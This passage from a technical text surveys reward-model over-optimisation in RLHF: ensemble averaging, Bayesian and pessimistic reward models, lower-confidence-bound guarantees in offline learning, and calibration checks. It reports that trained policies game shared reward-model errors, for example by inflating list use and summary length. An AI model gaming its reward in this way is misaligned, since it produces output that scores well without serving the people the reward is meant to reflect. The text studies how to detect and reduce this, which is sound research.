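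Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They compared ensembles whose five members differed from the start of pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in the final training on preferences. On a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by the mean reward of the first kind of ensemble beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the second kind and 85.3% for a single reward model. Taking the mean usually did as well, or nearly as well, as any other rule, and taking the minimum did worse overall.

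All five members could still make the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%. In the preference data, the share was about 8% for both preferred and rejected answers, so people's choices did not show a preference for lists. Summaries doubled in length when the training rewarded quality, and lost their numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. The members agreed in all these cases, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the errors. The team thinks all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

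The reward models' scores for a prompt could also differ by arbitrary constants, which distort the minimum score across models but don't change the ranking by mean score. The team therefore added a training term that keeps the scores near zero.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, have since proved when averaging works. Suppose independent training runs produce bounded reward models, and a language model maximises their mean score minus a KL penalty. As the number n of reward models grows, this language model's true reward approaches that of a language model trained on the average reward model over all such runs, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. The ensemble therefore solves the problem if that average is the true reward function, but if all the runs share a bias, a larger ensemble only reproduces the bias more exactly.

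A weak KL penalty makes shared errors worse. If the reward model overrates an answer by 1, the answer's probability relative to correctly scored ones rises by a factor of e^(1/λ), which is 7.4 for λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 for λ = 0.1. The error can be arbitrarily large even if the reward model fits its training data perfectly, because the comparisons record which answer people preferred but not by how much.

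### Bayesian and pessimistic reward models since then

Later work tries to estimate uncertainty better or to avoid using an ensemble. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced over-optimisation with three output layers on one shared network, which takes fewer computing resources than three separate networks. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) used an approximate posterior over part of the network's weights for the same purpose. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treated the reward itself as a random quantity and inferred a posterior from a few user-supplied examples.

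Other methods make the reward model pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) take the answer that the reward model scores highest among several, then adjust the model to score such answers lower while still fitting the human preferences. On a summarisation task, this raised the share of summaries that beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. They could then train a language model on the adjusted reward without a KL penalty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the minimum over an ensemble in a method that trains directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

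Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise answers that look unfamiliar. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the score. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers with best-of-n sampling, first at the n with the highest accuracy and then at n = 512.

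| Rule for picking the answer | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH-500) | Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty clearly helps, but on the two tasks for which the second network had no training data, ignoring the reward model worked better than using it with the penalty. The reward model was apparently misleading on those tasks, and a penalty of that size did not correct for this.

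Hahami and colleagues offer a way to set the size of a variance penalty. If reward uncertainty is Gaussian, their pessimistic rule is the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty. Calibration is then essential, because the rule fixes the multiplier and a developer can no longer tune it to compensate for an underestimated variance. With five ensemble members, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%, and using 17 members only halves that error.

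*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to estimate this uncertainty and finds that the network's size and initialisation matter most. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose language models, and would probably have done better starting from models already tuned to score answers.

So averaging reward models reduces over-optimisation, and a good penalty on unfamiliar answers reduces it further, but neither reliably removes an error that every reward model shares. This doesn't contradict the result about posterior means, because five networks that each fit the same data as well as possible are not five draws from a posterior. With a correct posterior, no penalty could lower the average regret. The experiments show that a developer who averages an ensemble can't assume that the result minimises regret.

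### Why pessimism has guarantees of its own

Pessimism also has theoretical support in offline learning, where an agent has logged data and can't experiment. Petrik and colleagues reject the LCB rule, which picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound, but many others recommend it. Both sides have proofs, but the proofs average over different things. As Petrik and colleagues explain, frequentist regret fixes the true reward function and averages over the datasets it could have produced, while Bayesian regret fixes the dataset and averages over the reward functions that could have produced it.

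The frequentist guarantee has a short proof. Suppose that, for most datasets, the estimate for every action a is within a margin bₐ of its true value, and that the agent subtracts bₐ from the estimate to get the lower bound.

1. The chosen action is worth at least its own lower bound.
2. That bound is at least as high as the lower bound of any other action a.
3. The lower bound of a is at least its true value minus 2bₐ.

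The agent therefore falls at most 2bₐ short of any action a. This margin is small for an action that appears many times in the log, however rarely the other actions appear. An agent that takes the highest raw estimate has no such guarantee, because it may pick an action whose only trial happened to go well.

Sentenac and colleagues describe similar results, in which the LCB rule can compete with any policy that the data cover well. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the shortfall of a pessimistic version of best-of-n sampling shrinks like 1/√n, where n is now the amount of data. Xu and colleagues' guarantee also requires the data to cover the comparison policy.

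An example shows how the two kinds of regret are related. Suppose we know from a log that one action, s, is worth exactly 1. The log also contains one trial of each of ten other actions, measured with an error of standard deviation 1. These ten actions are all worth 0 in case A and 2 in case B. The table shows the average regret, over repeated datasets, of an LCB rule that subtracts three standard deviations.

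| Rule | Regret in case A | Regret in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Highest lower confidence bound | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Highest posterior mean (A and B equally likely beforehand) | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The first two rules have almost the same worst-case regret over cases A and B. Sentenac and colleagues note that worst-case regret also does not distinguish the LCB rule from its optimistic opposite in offline learning. The advantage of pessimism appears when we compare the rules with s, the action with good data. The LCB rule almost never does worse than s, while taking the highest estimate does worse 82% of the time in case A.

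The posterior mean does best because the agent knows from its prior that the ten actions have the same value, so the average of the ten trials nearly always shows which case is true. An agent wrongly certain of B would have a regret of 1 in case A on every dataset, but the LCB rule would still be safe.

This is consistent with the Bayesian result. For each dataset, the posterior-mean rule has the lowest regret averaged over the posterior, so it also has the lowest regret averaged over datasets and reward functions drawn from the prior. A pessimistic rule can beat it for particular reward functions, but not on that overall average. The LCB guarantee requires no prior, which is a good reason to use LCB when nobody can defend a choice of prior.

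### Four checks, in order

The first check is calibration on preferences that the agent has not learned from. *RewardUQ* groups a model's predictions and compares the average predicted probability in each group with the share of people who actually had that preference. If the cook assigns a probability of 0.6 to each of 100 guests choosing fish and only 45 do, the gap is three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The same test works for ranges: if a model's range for the probability of a preference is 0.7 to 0.9 and the share is 0.6, the lower limit is 0.1 too high.

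A model can pass a calibration check by giving very wide ranges or by predicting the average for everyone, so *RewardUQ* also counts how often the model is confidently right and confidently wrong. The test answers should include some from the trained policy. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about the best of 16 answers. It also helps to compare simple features of the answers before and after training, such as their length or how often they use lists, because a large change can reveal an error that all the reward models share.

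Next, the designer can compare predicted with realised regret in cases where the true reward function is available, for example from simulated users or from a few real people who answer many more questions than usual. The agent chooses a policy using the usual evidence and records the value and regret it expects. If its posterior is correct, the differences between prediction and outcome average zero, even though the agent picked the policies that looked best. The test has to use those policies because the optimiser's curse may not show up in policies picked at random. For 100 guests with a predicted regret of 4, the standard error is about 0.5, so a realised regret of 4.5 could easily be due to chance, but 7 would show that something is wrong.

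The third check is to change the prior and the reward scale within reasonable limits and plan again. The cook's choice changes if the probability of R1 falls below 0.55 or the rewards under R2 grow by a factor of 1.23. If the correct probability of R1 could be as low as 0.5, Russo and Van Roy's ratio is at most 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, so serving fish has an average regret of at most 5. The regret figures also depend on the unit of reward. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) fixes the unit by making the absolute values of the reward weights add up to 1. That unit is a convention, so another is worth trying.

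The last check is how much the policy's regret varies across posterior samples. Brown and Niekum draw reward functions from the posterior, compute the policy's regret under each, and sort the results from lowest to highest. They want a bound that the regret stays within with 95% probability, so they take a value slightly above the 95th percentile to allow for the limited number of samples. With 1,000 independent samples and 95% confidence, the bound is the 961st value instead of the 950th. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

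This check comes last because every sample comes from the posterior being tested, so the check can't reveal possibilities that the posterior leaves out. For example, the cook who never considered vegetarians would find a regret of 0 in nearly every sample.
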